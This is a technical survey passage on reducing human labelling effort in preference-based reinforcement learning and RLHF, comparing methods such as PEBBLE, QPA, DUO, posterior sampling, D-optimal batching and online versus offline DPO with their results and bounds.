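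How well a restriction works also depends on the quality of the behaviour that the policy has to stay near. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with a method that kept the hand-written reward, penalised departures from the reference policy and used no labels. PBRR did better, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the other method's penalty. When the reference behaviour is poor, staying close to it rules out much of the possible improvement, and labels on new behaviour can be worth collecting.

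A varied record with wide coverage gives the judge more to compare and may contain parts of a better policy. But Li and colleagues found that it can also make offline learning more sensitive to errors in the reward, because the agent has more ways to stay within the record while doing the task badly. Learning from recordings of only safe, competent behaviour is less sensitive to these errors and may therefore need fewer labels. However, such recordings limit what the agent can learn, and if the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, even a perfect reward may not produce the right policy.

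## Returning to the human while the policy trains

A policy that has to stay near labelled behaviour can't find improvements elsewhere. Engineers can instead let the policy change freely and have people label its new behaviour as it appears. These labels cover what the agent actually does, and a few rounds of labelling may be enough.

### PEBBLE: exploring first, then asking in rounds

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) had the agent explore for 10,000 steps before any labelling, then collected labels in rounds during training. During exploration, the agent's reward for reaching a state s is log‖s − sₖ‖, where sₖ is the k-th closest state in its record. This reward is about 2.3 at a distance of 10 and zero at a distance of 1, so the agent seeks states unlike those it has already visited.

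With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three tasks in which simulated robots walk or run. A rebuilt version of the 2017 system fell short of its own true-reward counterpart even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also used a training algorithm that reuses old experience, so we can't attribute the whole gap to exploration. But adding the exploration phase to the 2017 system improved it on two of the three tasks, and PEBBLE did better on the four-legged robot with exploration than without it. These tests support exploring before asking for labels, but they don't show when people can stop providing them, because every version kept collecting labels during training.

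The researchers also labelled some behaviour themselves, which took at most an hour. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 labels, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. On a walking task, a two-legged robot got the maximum score under the benchmark's own reward while walking on one leg. With 200 human labels, it learned to walk on both.

Choosing questions by uncertainty helped on the four-legged robot but not on the two simpler ones. Other studies also found that questions that look informative often do little better than random ones.

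### Asking about states the agent has left behind

PEBBLE draws its questions from everything the agent has done so far, including much that the current policy would not repeat. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this explains the disappointing results. An answer can improve the reward model overall without improving it in the states the agent now visits.

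Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem on a flat map. The agent starts at (1, 1), has to reach (10, 10), and can move up to one unit along each axis per step. A scripted judge prefers segments that stay closer to the goal and answers only eight questions, each comparing two five-step segments. They ran PEBBLE with questions chosen at random from all experience, by ensemble disagreement, or from the most recent experience. Random choice and disagreement mostly picked segments from parts of the map that the current policy no longer visited. Recent segments produced a much better agent. Its learned reward differed from the true reward but discouraged detours more strictly.

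A short calculation shows why accuracy in the visited states matters. Suppose the reward model's average error is ε over the states and actions that the policy visits, and the training algorithm adds an average error of α when it estimates values. The average error in the policy's estimated values is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in value. Errors in states that the policy never visits don't appear in the bound.

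However, the bound applies only to the current policy. Once the policy improves and visits new states, errors in those states start to matter. The reward learned for the speeding car was exactly right below 40 km/h but didn't help at 60 km/h. The human therefore has to keep labelling recent behaviour as the behaviour changes.

### What recent questions save

The full method, QPA, makes three changes to PEBBLE. It picks its questions at random from a pool of the latest trajectories, usually ten. It takes half the experience for each training update from the same pool. It also cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

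The table gives average results over five runs with a scripted judge. SURF is an earlier interleaved method that adds unlabelled pairs to its training data when the reward model assigns one answer a probability close to 1. The last two rows show success rates.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
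| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah robot, running | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Cheetah robot, running | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid robot, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
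| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On the walking task, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE with 150. With the four-legged robot, QPA needed 600 labels to do about as well as PEBBLE with 1,000. QPA's advantage over SURF was smaller, and on the walking task it had nearly disappeared at 150 labels. The differences between QPA and PEBBLE on the robot-arm tasks may be due to chance, since the standard deviation on the drawer task was over 40 points.

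Recent questions account for a good part of the gain. When Hu and colleagues added them to PEBBLE and changed nothing else, performance rose considerably on all three tasks they tried. QPA also beat PEBBLE on the cheetah task with 100 labels from two human labellers, who could skip pairs that were hard to judge without using up any of the 100.

In the main experiments, labelling ended before training did. On the four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving once the labels ran out. When a further test spread more labels over the whole of training, QPA ended training ahead of the true-reward agent on four-legged running. A reward model fitted to recent behaviour may therefore guide a policy for only a short time after the last label. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward model could also do badly, as happened when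 McKinney and colleagues retrained policies on rewards from an interleaved method.

### Old experience and varied experience

Hu and colleagues also tested a compromise, drawing 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history and the rest from its latest behaviour. Performance fell on the walking and running tasks. They argue that searching old experience for good behaviour wastes labels because it succeeds only by chance. The agent's own exploration was still useful, since the policies got worse when the researchers removed the part of the training algorithm that rewards variety in the agent's actions.

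This test is good evidence against asking about old experience, much of which comes from weaker policies. It is less informative about asking people to compare different kinds of competent behaviour, and *PB²* (2025) argues that such variety matters. Suppose a robot has learned to crawl. Every recent clip shows crawling, so people can only choose the faster crawl, and the reward model never learns that they would prefer walking. *PB²* calls this a local optimum in the space of preferences and reports that single-agent methods can settle in one.

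*PB²* trains a population of policies that must behave differently while still satisfying the preferences collected so far. An ensemble of reward models doesn't provide this variety, because its members soon come to favour similar behaviour. According to the paper, a varied population gives people clips that are easier to tell apart, and the reward model learns more from few or inconsistent labels. *UBP2* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to direct the agent's exploration, and learns its reward from scratch without earlier recordings. Neither method has to finish labelling before training to get broad coverage.

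Questions about the agent's recent behaviour should save the most labels when the agent can improve by small steps and only one policy will use the reward. Broader questions are worth the extra labels when the policy has stopped improving, or when engineers want to reuse the reward. REGIME needs broad questions because it finishes labelling before its final policy exists. Even QPA needs some variety. With a pool of only five trajectories, it didn't always do better than with ten, possibly because the two segments in a pair were too alike.

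### Questions that are recent, uncertain and varied

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines these criteria. It scores each stored trajectory by summing log π(a|s) over its steps, where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action a in state s. It draws only from trajectories with above-average scores and favours the highest. Unlike QPA, it can use an old trajectory if the current policy would still act much the same way.

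The method then pairs up segments from these trajectories and discards every pair on which all the reward models predict the same winner. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. Suppose three reward models give segment A a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 chance of winning in one comparison, and a 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49 chance in another. PEBBLE's usual rule selects pairs with predictions near one half, so it would choose the second comparison. But all three models predict almost a tie there, so a person would find it hard to judge and the answer would improve the models little. DUO chooses the first comparison, where the gap is 0.7 instead of 0.03.

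Finally, DUO groups similar questions and asks one from each group, because two nearly identical questions in a batch waste a label. On walking, running and robot-arm tasks, it beat earlier interleaved methods while using as many labels or fewer. Each of the three criteria helped separately, and the method performed well when the simulated judges made mistakes.

*SENIOR* (2025) addresses another weakness of choosing by uncertainty, which can select clips where almost nothing happens. In a task where a robot grabs an apple, for example, the arm may barely move in either clip. The method favours clips with plenty of movement and pairs in which the movements differ, so that people can compare them with confidence.

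### Collecting many pairs and labelling a few

PEBBLE and QPA ask a fixed number of questions at fixed intervals. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead use the collected trajectories to decide when a batch is due and which pairs deserve a label. They assume, like REGIME, that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm repeats the following cycle:

1. **Fit the weights.** Estimate the weights from all the labels so far, and train a reference policy on the resulting reward.
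2. **Try a random variation.** Draw new weights at random around the estimate, with more variation in directions that the labels say little about, and train a policy on them.
3. **Store a pair.** Run the new policy and the reference policy once each, and store the two trajectories without asking anyone to compare them.
4. **Check the information.** Calculate how much the stored pairs would reveal if a judge labelled every one. If this is below a threshold, return to step 2.
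5. **Label a selection.** Choose the most informative stored pairs, have people label them in parallel, and return to step 1.

Both the threshold and the selection use the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ. As in REGIME, Σ records the directions that earlier comparisons have covered. The weights that remain plausible after a set of labels form an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det(Σ), so a larger determinant means fewer plausible weights. A D-optimal set of questions maximizes the determinant for a given number of labels.

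Finding the exact best set is a hard combinatorial problem, so the algorithm adds one pair at a time. If x is the difference in features between two trajectories, labelling that pair changes the determinant to

$$\det(\Sigma + xx^\top) = \det(\Sigma)\,\big(1 + x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x\big)$$

The best next pair is the one with the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the square of the score that REGIME uses. REGIME searches every possible pair of policies for the highest score, while this algorithm only checks a list of stored pairs.

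Suppose the two features are speed and smoothness, and Σ starts as the identity matrix. The batch contains one pair that differs by 3 in speed, one that differs by 3 in smoothness, and eight that differ by 1 in speed. Labelling all ten once would raise the speed entry of Σ to 1 + 9 + 8 = 18 and the smoothness entry to 10, which gives a determinant of 180. The algorithm first asks about the two pairs that differ by 3, which brings the determinant to 10 × 10 = 100. It then asks again about the pair that differs by 3 in speed, which raises the speed entry to 19 and the determinant to 190. This exceeds 180, so the algorithm stops after three labels instead of ten.

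The calculation counts the answer to a repeated question as new evidence. This is right for a simulated judge that makes independent random errors, but a person would probably repeat their first answer. Engineers could ask about a similar pair instead of repeating the question.

A new batch starts whenever the determinant would grow by a factor of 1 + C, where C is a setting. After T rounds of collecting pairs, the number of batches is at most

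$$\frac{d}{\log(1+C)}\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{bT}{d}\right)$$

where b depends on the scale of the features. With d = 10, C = 1 and b = 1, this is about 100 batches for 10,000 rounds and 133 for 100,000. Ten times as much training needs only a third more batches.

In their pole-balancing test, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also tried a version that collected batches but labelled every pair in them. It too did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, so the saving in labels came from D-optimal selection, while batching alone only reduced how often people had to answer. However, the task is easy, and a whole run took less than three minutes.

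### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) decide whether to request a label for each pair of trajectories as soon as the agent produces it. In every round, their algorithm runs the current policy and the previous one to generate the two trajectories. It then draws many pairs of reward models that fit the labels so far. For each pair of models, it compares their estimates of the difference in total reward between the trajectories. It requests a label only if these estimates differ on average by more than a threshold ε.

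For example, if one reward model scores trajectory A 1.2 higher than B and another scores it 0.4 lower, their estimates differ by 1.6, and a label would help show which model ranks the pair correctly. If the two models score A higher by 3.1 and 2.9, their estimates differ by only 0.2, and a label would add little information.

A lower threshold gives better policies but takes more labels. Wu and Sun set the threshold ε to T^(−β), where T is the number of rounds and β lies between 0 and ½. Ignoring factors other than T, regret (the total reward lost during training) grows as T^(1−β) and the number of labels grows as T^(2β). The table shows the result for 10,000 rounds.

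| β | Labels | Total regret | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| ½ | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The average loss is 1 divided by the square root of the number of labels, so halving the loss takes four times as many labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound showing that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on T in the worst case.

Their work also weakens the theoretical case for separation. One version of the algorithm handles general reward functions, and its bound on the number of labels depends on the complexity of the reward but not of the dynamics. With d linear features, the bound is of order κ²d²/ε², the same as REGIME's. The agent still needs many trajectories to learn the dynamics, but it can skip asking for labels it can already predict.

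An interleaved algorithm can therefore avoid using labels to learn the dynamics, even without a separate exploration phase. Wu and Sun's guarantee for this version is weaker than REGIME's in one respect, because it holds on average over a known distribution of possible tasks rather than for every task.

### Starting from labels that already exist

Engineers often have a set of old comparisons before they start. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, start with such a dataset and then collect new labels. Their algorithm, PSPL, describes the person who labelled the old data with two numbers, one for how well that person knows the true reward and one for how consistently their answers follow what they know.

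PSPL uses the old data to calculate how probable each combination of reward weights and dynamics is. In every episode, it draws two combinations at random according to these probabilities, works out the best policy for each, and runs both. A judge compares the two trajectories, and PSPL updates the probabilities. This technique, called posterior sampling, leads the agent to try any policy with a reasonable chance of being the best. After K episodes, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable combination.

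Leaving out constants and logarithms, the final policy's shortfall is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta\, S^2 A H^3}{K}}$$

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps. The quantity δ limits the chance that the old data alone would lead to a poor policy, and it shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. For a labeller who is wrong 10% of the time, 50 old comparisons make δ about 0.0001. If the labeller is wrong 30% of the time, it is about 0.014. Every episode uses a label, so a small δ directly reduces the number of new labels.

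This formula is too optimistic to use for planning. It gives the same δ for 50 comparisons whether the environment has ten states or a million. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor dataset coverage weakens the guarantee, but their formula for δ has no explicit term for coverage.

PSPL was tested on two small standard problems, swimming against a current and driving an underpowered car up a hill. With 1,000 old comparisons, it ended closer to the best policy than two earlier interleaved algorithms did. One of them, the algorithm from *Dueling RL*, cannot use old data and so received none, which gave PSPL an advantage. PSPL's results improved with larger datasets and with more knowledgeable or more consistent labellers. It also beat two methods that train on the old labels alone. This shows that new labels helped, but it doesn't show that they helped more than the same number of extra old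 labels would have.

In a test on image generation, PSPL started from 50,000 human comparisons and produced images with higher scores than an earlier algorithm did. The new labels came from an automatic scoring model, and training ran for 100,000 episodes for each group of prompts, which is more than people could have labeled.

### Fewer labels or fewer rounds

A method can reduce the number of labels, the number of times training stops to wait for them, or both. The table uses invented figures to compare three ways of training an equally good policy, assuming each answer takes four seconds and the computer takes 15 minutes between rounds to retrain and choose new questions.

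| Plan | Labels | Rounds | Time answering | Time between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose each question after the last answer | 100 | 100 | 7 minutes | 25 hours |
| Ask in five batches | 200 | 5 | 13 minutes | 1 hour |
| Ask everything before training | 500 | 1 | 33 minutes | None |

With short clips and several labellers, the plan with the most labels is the most convenient, since ten people could finish the labelling in a little over three minutes. If each answer takes a specialist ten minutes, 100 labels take 17 hours and 500 take 83 hours, so waiting for the computer is worthwhile.

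Wu and Sun's rule saves labels, but a judge has to be available throughout training because any round may produce a question whose answer affects the next policy. PSPL needs an answer in every episode. The benchmark experiments with PEBBLE and QPA needed the judge much less often. The judge gave 100 labels in ten sessions of ten on the two-legged walking task, 1,000 in ten sessions on the four-legged tasks, and 10,000 in 200 sessions on the humanoid task.

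The two goals can conflict in the algorithm by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, where the setting C controls how long each batch lasts. Raising C from 1 to 3 ends each batch when the determinant has quadrupled instead of doubled, which roughly halves the bound on the number of batches. But the regret bound grows with √(1 + C), so the bound on the labels needed for a given accuracy doubles. With larger batches, the agent collects more of its trajectories using an outdated estimate of what people want.

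## Separate, periodic and continuous labelling for language models

Engineers also train language models on people's choices, and studies often use tens of thousands of labels, whereas the simulated robots of 2017 learned from 700. At the 57 seconds per judgement that *PERSONAJUDGE* recorded, 20,000 labels take about 320 hours and 200,000 take about 3,200. Choosing whether to label before or during training can therefore add or save years of work.

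### The two phases in a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers usually treat the prompt as the state, the whole answer as a single action and the language model as the policy.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) followed what Li and Yan describe as the standard sequence. Engineers first fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote. They sample pairs of answers from this starting model, have people choose between them, and fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then train the language model π to maximise

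$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and π_ref is the starting model. The KL term is the average logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to give its answers. It limits over-optimisation by keeping the model close to the kind of answers that people labelled. The best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, making the model's typical answers 1,000 times as likely as before costs only about 0.14 points of reward.

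The task ends after a single answer, so the model has no dynamics to learn. REGIME's proven saving came from learning the dynamics without labels, so this argument for separation doesn't apply here.

### Four schedules for the same labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared four labelling schedules. Each schedule started from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model, which had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. The team used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with one query per prompt.

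A simulated judge answered the queries. The judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human choices. It sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes chose the answer with the lower score.

| Schedule | Source of the answers | Pair shown to the judge | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Starting model | Random | Once, after all labels |
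| Periodic | Model from the latest round | Random | From the starting weights, every 25,600 labels |
| Continuous | Current model | Random pair from 16 answers | A small update every 64 labels |
| Continuous with uncertain pairs | Current model | Most uncertain pair from 16 answers | A small update every 64 labels |

The periodic schedule has a round every 400 batches of 64 labels. In each round, the team refitted the reward model to all the labels so far and retrained the language model, which then wrote the answers for the next round. Shorter rounds work better, but each one requires training both models again. The continuous schedules avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models.

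The team measured each model's win rate on 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. Continuous training with uncertain pairs used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that separate training reached with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without listing their values, so the clearest comparison is the number of labels each method needs to reach the same performance. All three alternatives did much better than separate training. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that the periodic and plain continuous schedules fell short of the schedule that used uncertain pairs.

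### Choosing the uncertain pairs

The reward model for uncertain pairs is an epistemic neural network, which gives a range of plausible rewards for an answer. It has a main reward network and an ensemble of 100 members. Each member adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones where labels are plentiful, so the members agree there, but the random differences remain where labels are scarce. The extra networks add less than 5% to the reward model's size.

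For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. The program sends the judge the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions have the highest variance. This is essentially the 2017 ensemble disagreement rule, with 100 reward models instead of three. Because the current model writes all the answers, this method also avoids the query-policy misalignment found in PEBBLE.

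One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would give the reward model almost no information. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers for the judge to choose between.

The ensemble picked these examples before training on any labels, so part of the benefit may come from avoiding near-duplicates. Engineers could also do this when they choose every question before training.

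### A small push that prevents collapse

Continuous training often improves a language model for a while and then makes it much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 70% chance of beating answer B. Training normally raises the probability of A with a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and lowers the probability of B with a signal of −0.2. The team added a small positive number, ε, to both signals. If ε were 0.05, the signals would become 0.25 for A and −0.15 for B. Training would still favour A, but it would push B down less than it pushes A up.

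Adding ε probably helps because a model can otherwise keep lowering the probability of rejected answers without limit. This raises the probability of other answers, which may include bad ones that the model has never sampled. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version also avoids the collapse, but both gave worse results than adding ε.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way repeated training can go wrong. Some methods penalise departures from the previous round's model instead of the starting model, so each round adds the full effect of the reward again. After five rounds with β = 0.1, the reward affects the model as strongly as it would in one round with β = 0.02. In the paper's chat experiment, one such method peaked at a win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9%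 by the fifth. A corrected version kept improving and reached 44.1%.

### How much of the gain comes from timing

Comparing periodic with separate training gives the cleanest test of timing, because both use the same training rule and the judge sees random pairs in both. Periodic training does better, which shows that labels on a newer model's answers are more useful than additional labels on the starting model's answers.

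The periodic schedule can't help explain the result at 20,000 labels, because its first round ends at 25,600 labels and until then it is the same as the separate schedule. Only a comparison with the plain continuous schedule can help show how much each cause contributed to the tenfold saving.

Plain continuous training differs from separate training in several ways. It adds ε to the training signal, and it trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers as well as the pair the judge saw. It also trains on answers to further prompts, which only the reward model scores. Separate training uses only one random pair per prompt, in both orders. None of these additions needs more labels, so engineers could try them after labelling has ended. Some of the advantage of continuous training may therefore come from making better use of the reward model.

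Comparing the two continuous schedules isolates the effect of question choice fairly well. Their reward models also differ slightly in design, but Asghari and colleagues found that the other schedules didn't benefit from the more complex main reward network. Choosing uncertain pairs produced a large further improvement, with the timing unchanged.

No schedule combined separate labelling with choosing uncertain pairs. Such a schedule would keep the starting model fixed, collect labels for its most uncertain pairs, and train the language model once at the end. The experiment doesn't show whether it would need nearly 200,000 labels to match the best schedule or not many more than 20,000.

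The separate schedule also benefited from evaluations that the label count leaves out. The team saved the language model every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. With 200,000 labels, comparing the saved versions, about 20 in all, takes roughly 20,000 extra evaluations by the simulated judge. A project with human judges would have to pay for those evaluations or find another way to decide when to stop training.

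### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels with their best method would match a billion with separate training. They base this on a curve for the win rate after n labels,

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where a and b are numbers fitted separately for each method. If both methods follow such curves, the labels that separate training needs grow as a power of the labels that the better method needs. The reported matches, 20,000 with 200,000 and a million with a billion, imply a power of about 2.2. With a power of 1.8, the projected saving at a million labels would fall from 1,000-fold to about 230-fold.

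The projection extends the curve for separate training to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used and assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In an earlier study, the same research group found that the curves for all its methods seemed to level off, and attributed this to the limited capacity of the reward model. The thousandfold saving is a forecast, unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured in one simulated setting.

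### Informative questions about a fixed model

That earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to the missing schedule. It kept the language model fixed and used the labels only to improve a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model, wrote 100 answers, and the program chose two for a simulated judge to compare. The reward model updated after every 32 labels.

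The final system didn't train the language model either. It generated 100 answers to each new prompt and returned the one with the highest modelled reward. The team compared four ways of choosing the pairs:

- **Passive sampling** takes two random answers.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favours answers with a high modelled reward but ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** picks the pair with the greatest ensemble disagreement.
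- **Double Thompson sampling** picks one ensemble member at random and takes its favourite answer, then does the same with another member. If both choose the same answer, it draws the second member again.

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance that passive sampling reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. A saving this large is therefore possible without retraining the language model during labelling.

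Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind. It kept selecting answers with uncertain rewards for labelling, even when earlier labels had shown that those answers were poor. OPRIDE avoids this waste in robot tasks by choosing queries based on uncertainty about value. The rule Asghari and colleagues used in 2026 is close to infomax, but it probably wastes fewer queries because a language model that keeps improving writes fewer poor answers.

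The fixed-model study doesn't fully settle whether labelling can stop before training. Returning the best of 100 answers is a simple policy, and double Thompson sampling selects for labelling the answers that plausible versions of this policy would return. The choice of answers to label therefore changes as the policy improves, even though the language model stays the same. The final answers also come from the same language model as the labelled ones, so the reward model never has to score the unfamiliar text that a newly trained model might write.

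A fixed language model makes labelling more convenient, because engineers can generate all the candidate answers in advance and only a small reward network has to update between batches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that making people wait while a program generates questions may be impractical. With a fixed model, they would hardly have to wait, even though later questions depend on their earlier answers.

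### Direct preference optimisation

Many engineers skip the reward model altogether and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023. DPO relies on a formula for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

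$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the terms with Z(x) cancel in the Bradley-Terry formula. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on one label is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

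where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose β = 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the language model implies a 53% chance that the judge prefers y⁺.

Offline DPO has no separate reward-modelling phase, but it trains on a fixed set of answers that were all labelled before training. Online DPO collects labels on the model's answers during training. *BPO* (2024) calls a method on-policy only if it consistently trains on answers from the current model.

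Many schedules lie between these extremes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online version, in which a copy of the language model writes the answers and is updated every s training steps. Setting s to 1 makes the method fully online.

### Fresh answers without fresh labels

Online DPO usually beats offline DPO, but not always because a judge provides new information. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compared the two using the same original labels. In the iterative version, a separate reward model learned from these labels and then judged new answers in each of three rounds, with no further queries to the original judge.

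They also tested DP3O, which generates no new answers. It fits a separate reward model to the original labels, then runs DPO on a mixture of those labels and the reward model's predicted probabilities. If the reward model gives the preferred answer an 80% chance of winning and the mixture weights the two equally, DPO trains towards 90% instead of 100%.

The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the dataset. The language model had 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger reward model served as the judge. The last two columns show results from experiments with some of the labels reversed.

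| Method | New answers | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | 63% | 49% | 38% |
| DP3O | No | 68% | 60% | 40% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 73% | 54% | 11% |

With no reversed labels, DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The other half came from training on new answers that the reward model had scored. The whole improvement was therefore possible with labelling finished before training. Comparing only offline and online DPO can overstate the disadvantage of separation, because an ordinary two-phase method can also score new answers with its reward model.

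Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that a separate reward model learns more reliably because it has less freedom to fit errors. Its final layer turns each answer into one number, while DPO adds up the change in each token's probability. When they reversed labels at random, DPO could memorise the errors, but the separate reward model could not. Asghari and colleagues found that continuous training without a reward model wasn't competitive.

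With 45% of labels reversed, iterative DPO trained repeatedly on answers that a poor reward model had picked as best and worst, and it finished far below offline DPO. This shows the danger of relying on a frozen reward model. New labels might have corrected the reward model, but only if they were more accurate than the old ones.

### What labels on the starting model can't provide

One theoretical reason to ask about new answers is that if the starting model rarely writes good ones, most pairs from it will compare two mediocre answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues studied how this changes as DPO trains a model on its own labelled answers. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the ideal model's answers. C is at most the largest ratio, over all answers, of the ideal model's probability to the starting model's.

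To bring the error in the model's parameters down to ε, any method that samples only from the starting model needs, in the worst case, a number of labels of order

$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}$$

On-policy DPO needs only about

$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where R limits the distance between the starting and ideal parameters. With R = 7, C = 1,100 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 110,000 labels for the starting model's answers and 4,900 for on-policy DPO. Both methods need about C labels before they learn much. After that, on-policy DPO writes better answers in each round, so the next labels are more informative.

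These formulas leave out constants and the number of features. Including the number of features could reduce the advantage, because the bounds for the two methods differ by a factor that grows with it.

The lower bound also covers only one way of labelling first, with pairs drawn at random from the starting model. Engineers could instead choose a varied set of answers in advance. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose a method that takes half its answers from the current model and half from a fixed design, which engineers can prepare before training. The design spreads the answers' features evenly, much as REGIME does with its pairs. The method needs only two rounds, and its label bound doesn't depend on C. However, it requires a known list of features, and the starting model may almost never write some of the answers in the design.

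The accompanying experiments support on-policy training but don't measure whether it saves labels. On a summarisation task, on-policy DPO labelled new answers to every prompt in each of five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the labels from the first round. On-policy DPO did much better, but it used five times as many labels.

The team also trained an eight-billion-parameter chat model and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length. The win rate was 32% before training and 41.3% after three passes of offline DPO. With on-policy DPO, it was 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. On-policy training overtook offline training only in the second round, after it had received new labels.

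### Exploration that wastes questions

On-policy sampling can still miss good answers that the model rarely writes. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the recent methods for deliberate exploration encourage wider coverage by adding a bonus to a DPO-style objective.

Li and Yan show how such a bonus can backfire. In their example, one answer is worth 1 and two others are worth 0. The algorithm is uncertain how the two worthless answers compare with the good one, so the bonus makes it favour both. Because it draws both answers in each comparison from the same policy, it keeps comparing the worthless answers with each other. These labels don't show how either compares with the good answer, so the uncertainty and the bonus remain.

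With probability at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to β. If that ratio is 10, it lasts about 11,000 rounds. Collecting labels during training can therefore be very wasteful if the algorithm selects the wrong comparisons.

### Simulated judges and human readers

Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated judge to label the answers and to measure the win rate, so their experiment tests how quickly a method learns that judge's preferences. People might value different things in the final answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of the four schedules with human labels.

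The simulated judges were at least inconsistent, as a group of people would be. When Dwaracherla and colleagues asked their judge the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, which they compare to asking a different person each time. But as with the scripted teachers for robots, random errors can't reproduce human habits such as skimming long answers.

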